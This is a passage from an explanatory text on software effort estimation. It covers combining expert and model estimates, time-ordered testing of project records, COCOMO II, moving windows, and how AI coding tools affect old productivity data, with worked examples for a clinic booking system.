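| Correlation between the errors | Largest r at which a plain average still helps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 1.46 |
| 0.7 | 1.17 |
| 0.92 | 1.04 |

Averaging two sources gains little if they make the same mistakes, even if they are equally good. In the Kitchenham file, the errors of the three models had an average correlation of 0.92, so an equal average of the models and the human estimate gave three quarters of the weight to what was nearly a single estimate. The human errors had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.34 with the models' errors, which is low enough for averaging to help. But the weights that Ihsine and Ihsine report imply that each model's typical error was about 2.2 times the human one. That is far above the limit of about 1.4, beyond which an equal average of a model and the human estimate is less accurate than the human estimate alone.

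Their results for the other files fit the same pattern. The models were closer in accuracy there, but their errors had average correlations of 0.70 to 0.85, so combining them helped only a little. Combining an expert's estimate with one from a record-based rule is more promising than combining two models, provided that neither the expert nor the rule is much less accurate than the other.

### Why the human estimates in the Kitchenham file were so good

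The three models had only one input, the number of function points, whereas the company's estimators would have known the client, the system and the people. In most of the other studies where experts did better, the experts also had information that the models lacked.

Several people also contributed to each estimate. Jørgensen reports that the company's project manager and an independent estimator chose from eight methods, usually using two on small projects and three on larger ones. People in different roles then reviewed the estimate, and the company documented what it was based on. About 72% of the final estimates came from expert judgement, and most of the rest were averages of several methods, sometimes including formal models. Calling all of these "human" therefore leaves out part of the process. The purely expert estimates had an average relative error of 25% and the averaged ones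 27%, compared with 44% for a function-point model fitted to the company's own data. The company may have used expert judgement on its simpler projects, so the 25% and 27% figures don't show that averaging was useless.

The experts' estimates may also have been accurate partly because teams worked to them, which is possible when specifications are loose. A model fitted years later can't influence the work, so a comparison would then favour the expert. Kitchenham and colleagues concluded that the estimates had not affected the actual effort in their data, but other companies' records could still have this problem.

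The stage at which an estimate is made probably matters most for the clinic. Jørgensen classes the company's projects as maintenance, although they included some new development, and someone changing an existing system can look at the code. The estimate in the file is the first one the company recorded, but it may have been based on more information than the clinic's list contains. An error of 0.239 shows how accurate a careful, reviewed estimate of familiar work can be, and the supplier's developers should not expect to match it from twelve lines in a tender.

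### Language models that look up similar work

Language models might also combine the two sources by reading the description of new work, finding similar past items and proposing an estimate. Maha, Rahman and Roy (2026), in *Agile Story-Point Estimation*, tested this on tasks from 23 open-source projects. Their program converted each task's title and description into numbers representing its meaning, then used these to find the two to four most similar earlier tasks in the same project. A language model read those tasks with their story points and proposed an estimate for the new one. They used the oldest 80% of each project's tasks as the history and the newest 20% as the test.

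The new approach's estimates were off by an average of 1.6 to 2.0 story points, depending on the size of the project and the method of comparing texts. This was not significantly better than four older methods, and the results varied a lot by project. On Moodle, a teaching platform, the new approach was off by 2.1 to 2.3 points, compared with 3.6 to 6.3 for the older methods. On Appcelerator Studio, a programming tool, it was also off by 2.1 to 2.3 points, but the older methods were off by only 1.5 to 1.6.

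In one of their examples, the new task was to update a software component to a newer version. The program found three earlier updates of that component, which the team had rated at 8, 3 and 1 points. The descriptions were very similar, but one update was apparently eight times as much work as another. Two tenders with similar wording could differ just as much in the work they require.

The language model was small, with about 3 billion parameters, and stronger models might do better. But the test was very different from estimating a whole project for a proposal. The tasks were small, and the correct answer was the number of points developers had assigned, not the time the work took. The data also left out tasks whose descriptions had changed after the team rated them, which are those most like the clinic's requirements. Maha and colleagues suggest showing developers the similar tasks during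 planning meetings. The supplier could do the same with old tenders, as long as it looked up the actual hours in its records.

### Combining the two estimates

AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation* quotes a later list of advice from Jørgensen that recommends combining simple, locally tailored models with expert estimates. The evidence above suggests doing so in this order:

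1. Someone who hasn't heard the client's budget or deadline, and preferably won't do the work, estimates from the tender and writes the figure down.
2. A second person calculates an estimate from the records without seeing the first.
3. The supplier corrects each figure for its usual bias.
4. If the two are reasonably close, it averages them on the logarithmic scale, by multiplying them and taking the square root.
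5. It does the same for past projects and uses the errors of those combined estimates to set the range.

For the dental practice, the developers' estimate of 10 months becomes 12 after correction. If similar projects in the records suggest 15 months, the combined estimate is √(12 × 15), or about 13.4 months. Weighting the two sources equally makes sense when the supplier doesn't know which is better. Kahneman and Tversky's correction is similar, but it gives the expert's figure a weight of ρ and the class average a weight of 1 − ρ.

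To justify using only one source, the supplier needs a track record for both at the same stage. If the correlation between their errors is about 0.3, the supplier should drop the weaker source only when the other is at least one and a half times as accurate. With only nine past projects, though, luck can easily make one source look almost twice as accurate. The supplier can justify using the developers' estimate alone when they have consistently been about twice as accurate as the records, which is most likely for changes to a system they already maintain. The supplier also has to rely on that estimate alone when the files contain nothing comparable.

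An estimate should rely on the records alone when nobody on the team has built anything similar, when every available estimator has heard the client's target, or when the expert's figure leaves out work that the records include. The last case applies to the clinic's project. Averaging the developers' corrected estimate of about seven months with the 12 months from the records gives a little over nine, and six of the supplier's nine booking systems took longer than that. Unless the developers can explain why this system should be so much quicker to build than the others, the supplier should use the 12 months.

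The same list includes the advice to "avoid early estimates based on highly incomplete information". A supplier that wants the contract can't wait, but it can estimate again once the requirements are clearer. Someone who hasn't seen the bid should make the new estimate, because the first figure is likely to act as an anchor.

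## Testing a database on later projects, and when its records are too old

The clinic's supplier can check whether its records predict anything. It estimates a project it has already finished, using only projects that had finished before that one began, and compares the estimate with what the project took.

### Why the order of the projects matters

Most published tests do something easier. The researchers hide one project at a time and estimate it from all the others, including later ones.

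Suppose a firm builds six systems of the same size and moves to a new development platform after the third. It estimates each system from the average of past systems on the same platform, or from all past systems if there are none:

| Project | Started | Finished | Platform | Actual hours | Estimate from all the others | Estimate from projects finished before it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
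| A | Jan 2021 | Dec 2021 | Old | 6,000 | | |
| B | Jan 2022 | Dec 2022 | Old | 6,400 | | |
| C | Jan 2023 | Oct 2023 | Old | 5,600 | | |
| D | Jan 2024 | Oct 2024 | New | 4,000 | 3,700 | 6,000 |
| E | Jan 2025 | Oct 2025 | New | 3,600 | 3,900 | 4,000 |
| F | Jun 2025 | Mar 2026 | New | 3,800 | 3,800 | 4,000 |

When D, E and F are each estimated from all the other projects, the estimates miss by an average of 200 hours. When each is estimated only from projects that had finished before it started, the average miss is 867 hours. Most of the difference comes from D, the first system on the new platform, because the first method uses the later projects E and F to estimate it. The second method also leaves E out of the estimate for F, because E began earlier but had not finished when F started, so its total was not yet known.

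Overlaps like this are common. Lokan and Mendes (2016), in *Investigating the use of moving windows to improve software effort prediction*, describe an insurance company where only 18 of the first 27 projects had finished when the 28th started.

A fair test therefore follows these steps:

1. Sort the projects by start date and set aside the later ones for testing.
2. For each test project, use only records of projects that had finished before it started.
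3. Describe the test project only by what was on file that day, such as the length of the tender list.
4. Recalculate everything the method learns from data, including growth factors, scaling and the choice of features.
5. Write down the estimate, add the project to the records once it has finished, and go on to the next.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. For example, if the supplier chose sector as a feature because it worked well across all nine booking systems, the later systems influenced the estimates for the earlier ones. The third step would rule out the epic counts that Rosa and Jardine used, because those counts included only epics with finished work.

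Colla (2026), in *A Capacity-Aware Parr Model for Agile Projects*, warns of the same problem within a single project. If an analyst splits a project's sprints (short work cycles) at random, the method learns from later sprints of the project it is forecasting. Colla recommends testing on whole projects and forecasting repeatedly as each one advances. The forecast must also use planned staffing, since nobody knows actual staffing in advance.

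### How much the easier test flatters a method

Sigweni, Shepperd and Turchi (2016), in *Realistic Assessment of Software Effort Estimation Models*, ran both kinds of test on two collections. They sorted the projects by completion date, estimated the fourth from the first three, added it to the records and carried on to the end. They used three versions of estimation by analogy, which differ in how they weight the features. The figures below combine all three:

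| Collection | Projects | Average miss, using all other projects | Average miss, in time order | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desharnais | 77 | 2,160 hours | 2,456 hours | 14% |
| Finnish | 406 | 2,646 hours | 3,920 hours | 48% |

The difference was barely significant for the Desharnais file (p = 0.047) but very clear for the Finnish one. To avoid biasing the result, one researcher ran the experiments, another hid the names of the methods, and the third analysed the figures without knowing which method was which.

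The error increases partly because the time-ordered test excludes later projects and partly because it has fewer records to work with, especially near the beginning. A firm starting its own file faces both difficulties, so the higher error is realistic for it. A firm that already has 300 records would probably do better than the average over the whole sequence.

The test may also slightly overstate accuracy. Because Sigweni and colleagues sorted projects by completion date, the estimate for one project could use records of another that finished after the first had started. They suggest correcting this in later work.

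Splitting projects chronologically does not always change the measured accuracy. In 2009, Lokan and Mendes compared random and chronological splits on 450 projects from a single company and 741 from other companies, all in the ISBSG collection, and found no effect on accuracy. In two of their other studies, random splits made estimates look significantly more accurate. Ihsine and Ihsine found that averaging models with equal weights improved accuracy in random splits but reduced it in chronological ones. Nobody can tell beforehand which collections are affected, so the supplier should keep projects in time order, which only requires recording two dates.

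### What a method has to beat

An average miss of 900 hours could be good or bad, depending on how much the projects vary. Shepperd and MacDonell propose comparing it with random guessing, which means using the actual effort of a randomly chosen past project as the estimate. The relative error is:

average miss of the method ÷ average miss of random guessing

A value of 100% means that the method is no better than picking a project out of a hat.

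For the supplier's nine booking systems, estimating each project's duration by picking one of the other eight at random is off by an average of 7.2 months. Using the median of the other eight is off by an average of 4.9 months, or 68% of that. A complicated method could therefore beat random guessing comfortably and still do worse than the median. The median is a better minimum standard because anyone can calculate it in a minute. Colla also includes it among the baselines, as the median remaining duration of comparable projects.

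Lokan and Mendes took projects from three Finnish organisations in time order and compared regression estimates with the mean and median effort of past projects. The regressions were significantly more accurate at all three organisations. Their estimates were still off by about 1,000 hours at the first, where the average project took 2,533 hours, by 1,600 to 3,000 at the second, where it took 4,773, and by about 300 at the third, where it took 2,015. The regressions used size in function points, which the clinic's supplier would not have from a list of twelve needs.

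A small firm has too few test projects to compare methods reliably. If two methods are equally good, a given one has a 19% chance of beating the other on at least four out of five projects by luck. The supplier should therefore keep the median unless another method does much better and there is a plausible reason for it, as there was with the new platform.

### COCOMO against newer methods

Researchers have proposed hundreds of estimating methods since the 1980s, usually comparing each with a few others of similar age. Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, checked whether the newer ones beat COCOMO II, whose constants date from 2000. Its formula is:

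effort = 2.94 × (thousands of lines of code)^(0.91 + 0.01 × sum of scale factors) × product of effort multipliers

The estimator rates five scale factors, such as how familiar this kind of software is, and 17 effort multipliers, such as the capability of the analysts. If every rating is average, the scale factors add up to 18.97 and each multiplier is 1. A system of 10,000 lines then takes 2.94 × 10^1.10, or about 37 person-months. If the analysts are rated very low, the estimate rises by a factor of 1.42, to about 53 person-months.

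Menzies and colleagues used four collections that contain all these ratings. The table gives the typical error of COCOMO II and three alternatives as a percentage of the error from random guessing. A regression tree repeatedly splits the projects into groups with similar effort. Whigham and colleagues proposed ATLM, a linear regression, as a standard baseline in *A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation* (2015).

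| Collection | Projects | COCOMO II | Regression tree | Most similar project | ATLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC81, from the 1970s | 63 | 3% | 13% | 30% | 75% |
| NASA93 | 92 | 15% | 34% | 33% | 53% |
| COC05 | 93 | 13% | 14% | 22% | 94% |
| NASA10 | 17 | 34% | 46% | 49% | 90% |

No method ranked significantly ahead of COCOMO II on any of the four. Two newer methods that discard unusual records before estimating, TEAK and PEEKING2, did not beat it either.

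Some of these wins are weaker evidence than others. The 3% is hardly a test of COCOMO, because the projects in COC81 helped to set its constants. On NASA10 the difference between COCOMO II, the regression tree and the most similar project could be chance. Barry Boehm, who created COCOMO, is also one of the researchers, although the researchers published their procedure and most of the data. The alternatives used data from all the other projects in each collection, including later ones, which should have helped them against COCOMO.

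The NASA10 test is the closest to a real forecast because it applies constants from 2000 to projects that finished up to ten years later. Its 34% error is respectable for constants that old.

The clinic's supplier can't use COCOMO II directly, because the formula needs the number of lines of code and the supplier has only twelve sentences, but it can use the finding about calibration. Menzies and colleagues cut the rating scale to three levels (below average, average and above average) and reset the two main constants, 2.94 and 0.91, using only eight randomly chosen projects. The errors on the four collections were 8%, 17%, 19% and 40%, close to those of the full model. Even four projects gave fairly similar results. This supports adjusting a borrowed rule with a handful of the supplier's own records.

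### Using only recent records

Old records may mislead if a firm has changed how it works. One remedy is a moving window, which keeps only the most recent projects, either a fixed number or those from the last few years. In 2002, Kitchenham and colleagues suggested a window of 30 projects after finding that their regression changed from one period to the next.

Lokan and Mendes have tested windows at four organisations, always estimating each project from those that had finished before it began:

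| Organisation | Projects | Period | Result of using a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed industries, from ISBSG | 228 | 1994–2003 | Worse with up to 23 projects; about 15% better on MMRE with 85 or more, but no significant gain in hours |
| A, insurance | 200 | 1988–2007 | No significant difference at any size from 20 to 110 |
| B, public administration | 103 | 1991–2007 | No significant difference at any size from 15 to 50 |
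| C, insurance | 95 | 1982–2007 | Worse at every size from 15 to 50, by up to 45% |

The gain at the first organisation may be partly due to the error measure, MMRE, which favours low estimates. The organisation's productivity was improving slightly, so a window of recent projects would tend to give lower estimates. When Lokan and Mendes defined the window by time instead, using three to four years of records reduced the average error in hours by about 4%.

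Using only a window of recent projects helps when productivity is changing and there are enough recent projects to measure it. At organisations A and C, hours per function point showed no steady trend, so discarding old projects mostly discarded useful information. C's first ten projects were spread over 18 years and were mostly large new developments, while the other 85 came from the last seven and a half years and were mostly enhancements. Larger windows included some of those first ten. Lokan and Mendes conclude that C should drop those ten and keep everything after them. The useful cut-off was the point where the work changed, and no fixed window size would have matched it.

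Windows also need more records than most firms have. Lokan and Mendes estimate that regression on varied projects needs at least 40 or so. *Investigating the Significance of the Bellwether Effect to Improve Software Effort Prediction* (2018) reports that the best window is 50 to 80 exemplary projects, all at most two years old. A firm would have to finish at least 25 suitable projects a year to fill that window.

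A firm with ten records can still ask a simpler question: how many recent projects should set its average hours per requirement? Suppose it finishes one project a year, and that hours per requirement vary between projects with a spread of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Using more projects averages out this variation, but the average then describes an older way of working. For the last k projects, the typical error in the firm's current level is:

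√[(yearly change × (k + 1) ÷ 2)² + 0.5² ÷ k]

The yearly change is also on the logarithmic scale, and (k + 1) ÷ 2 is the average age of the projects in years. As factors, the errors are:

| Projects used | Productivity stable | Hours per requirement fall 5% a year | Hours per requirement fall 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × or ÷ 1.42 | × or ÷ 1.44 | × or ÷ 1.63 |
| 3 | × or ÷ 1.33 | × or ÷ 1.36 | × or ÷ 1.70 |
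| 5 | × or ÷ 1.25 | × or ÷ 1.31 | × or ÷ 2.03 |
| 9 | × or ÷ 1.18 | × or ÷ 1.36 | × or ÷ 3.09 |

When change is slow, five records give slightly better estimates than nine, but the difference is too small to matter, so a small firm should ordinarily keep all its records. A window of two or three projects is justified only when change is rapid, and even then the estimate is poor.

### AI coding tools and old records

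Software firms are now changing rapidly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per developer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

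The company reached the target in the tenth month. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used the tools and kept rising with use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, the researchers estimated the gain at about 1.5 times. The added pull requests were larger than before, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. Most of the gain was in newer code, with very little in old systems, so a firm building a booking system from scratch would probably gain more than one altering a system from 2012.

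Meanwhile the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated tools did more of the reviewing, and human reviewers more often approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers, most respondents also reported more pull requests.

AI coding tools have increased the amount of code developers write by more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also used interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

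Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it relative to their own. AI and human effort are therefore mostly complements. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

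An estimator might hope to divide the old hours by the productivity gain. The rule from the supplier's five booking systems gave 6,200 hours for the clinic, and the answer depends entirely on which gain the estimator picks:

| Measure of output | Increase | 6,200 hours would become |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 180% | 2,200 hours |
| Pull requests per developer, company total | 100% | 3,100 hours |
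| Pull requests per developer, after adjustment | 50% | 4,100 hours |
| Projects | 50% | 4,100 hours |
| Releases | 30% | 4,800 hours |

None of these measures the change in hours per requirement. Commits and releases can also change in size, and developers on GitHub are not working under a clinic's contract. Earlier evidence varies even more. He and colleagues cite experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster, and a field study in which experienced developers were 19% slower.

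The hours also depend on how much of a project is coding. In this invented 6,000-hour project, coding takes 40%:

| Activity | Before AI tools | Coding time halves | Coding halves, review and testing grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Coding | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Review and testing | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,950 |
| Training, launch and management | 800 | 800 | 800 |
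| Total hours | 6,000 | 4,800 | 5,450 |

Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 3,600 hours. Duration may shrink less than effort, because the receptionists still have to explain how they handle double bookings and the clinic's managers may take as long as before to approve the result. AI may also help with requirements, but the two studies didn't measure that.

### What the databases and new models offer

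Owners of project databases have long seen their records go out of date. Before coding agents existed, QSM compared the typical business project of the 1980s with more recent ones. The older projects delivered 154% more new and modified code with 58% more effort, or about 60% more code per hour. An estimator who applied the old rate to lines of code in the newer projects would have underestimated the effort by almost 40%. Developers didn't necessarily become less productive, since later languages do more per line, but the comparison shows that an old rate can make estimates too low as well as too high.

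QSM's description of its database gives no figures for projects built with AI. A firm whose methods are changing should add to its own records the hours spent on each activity, which AI tools the team used, and what the team used them for.

*ACEM*, the cost model for software that agents write, offers a structure for such projects but no figures yet. It adds up three costs: the agents' use of language models, the time people spend supervising them, and computing infrastructure. Providers charge for language models by the token, a small piece of text. To allow for failed attempts, the model multiplies the tokens by:

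revision factor = 1 + (share of outputs rejected × extra attempts per rejection)

If reviewers reject 30% of the outputs and each rejection leads to 1.5 more attempts, the factor is 1.45. A second factor accounts for agents rereading a growing project history. Supervision cost depends on the number and length of reviews and the time people spend correcting rejected work.

In the paper's two examples, which use assumed numbers, a simple form field costs $0.38 in tokens and $6.51 in supervision, and a complex feature costs $35 in tokens and $118 in supervision. Human time costs more than tokens in both, but the formula leaves out the human work of planning and design, which is a large part of a project that starts from twelve needs.

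The full model has 30 constants for tokens alone, one for each of ten kinds of work at three levels of difficulty. The paper recommends at least three pilot tasks per constant, or 90 in all, though a small firm could group the work and use only five to eight constants. The paper also cites evidence that agents can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one run of a task as on another.

It also cites a more encouraging study, in which 22 developers completed 110 tasks with language models. Story points explained 72% of the variance in effort, and adding measures of how people worked with the model raised this to 80%. Size estimates were therefore still related to effort when AI wrote much of the code. This gives some support to keeping an existing rule for how effort rises with size and adjusting its estimates up or down overall.

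### Recalibrating from the first few new projects

The supplier can make that correction as its first projects with the new tools finish:

1. Mark the date when the way of working changed, and keep the older records.
2. For each new project, apply the old rule to the early count and divide the actual hours by the result.
3. Take the average of the logarithms of these ratios.
4. Move the old rule only part of the way towards that average, and further as more projects finish.
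5. Widen the range to allow for the uncertain level.
6. Record the old estimate, the corrected one and the plain median for the next project before it starts, and compare all three when it ends.

How far to move depends on how much individual projects vary and how much the general level might have shifted. If n is the number of new projects, the share of the way is:

n ÷ (n + project spread² ÷ level spread²)

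If both spreads are 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, one new project moves the rule half of the way, two move it two thirds and three move it three quarters.

If three new projects took 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 times the hours the old rule predicts, the geometric mean of these ratios is 0.70. Moving three quarters of the way from no change to 0.70 on a logarithmic scale gives 0.77, which reduces the clinic's 6,200 hours to about 4,800. Starting from the 30% rise in releases instead would give 0.72, so the starting assumption matters little after only three projects.

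The 95% range is about a factor of 3.1 either way. It was 4.1 before any new project had finished, and would be 2.7 if the level were known exactly. These figures leave out the uncertainty in the old rule's slope, which is considerable with only five old projects.

The ratio from the three projects may be too low, because quick projects finish first. A project that has already used 80% of the old estimate and is still running will end with a ratio above 0.8, so the supplier should look at its unfinished projects before trusting 0.70. It can also check the parts of projects that are complete. If requirements work on four new projects took as long as it used to, the supplier can leave the hours for that work uncorrected, and it will know this months before any of the projects is finished.

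Duration needs its own ratios because a team may work 0.7 times the hours but take 0.95 times the months if it spends the time saved waiting for approvals.

The supplier also has to decide when to recalibrate. *ACEM* recommends doing so whenever the agent, the model, the instructions to it or the type of software changes. A firm that finishes two projects a year can't recalibrate that often. He and colleagues found no clearly larger gain for AI users after any of three major model releases, but output did grow with accumulated use. A move from line completion to autonomous agents is probably a better reason to recalibrate than a new version of the same tool.

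The firm can also compare its estimates with actual results. Half of all projects should take less than their median estimates. If the estimates are sound, the chance of four in a row doing so is one in 16, which is reason enough to check the level of the estimates again.
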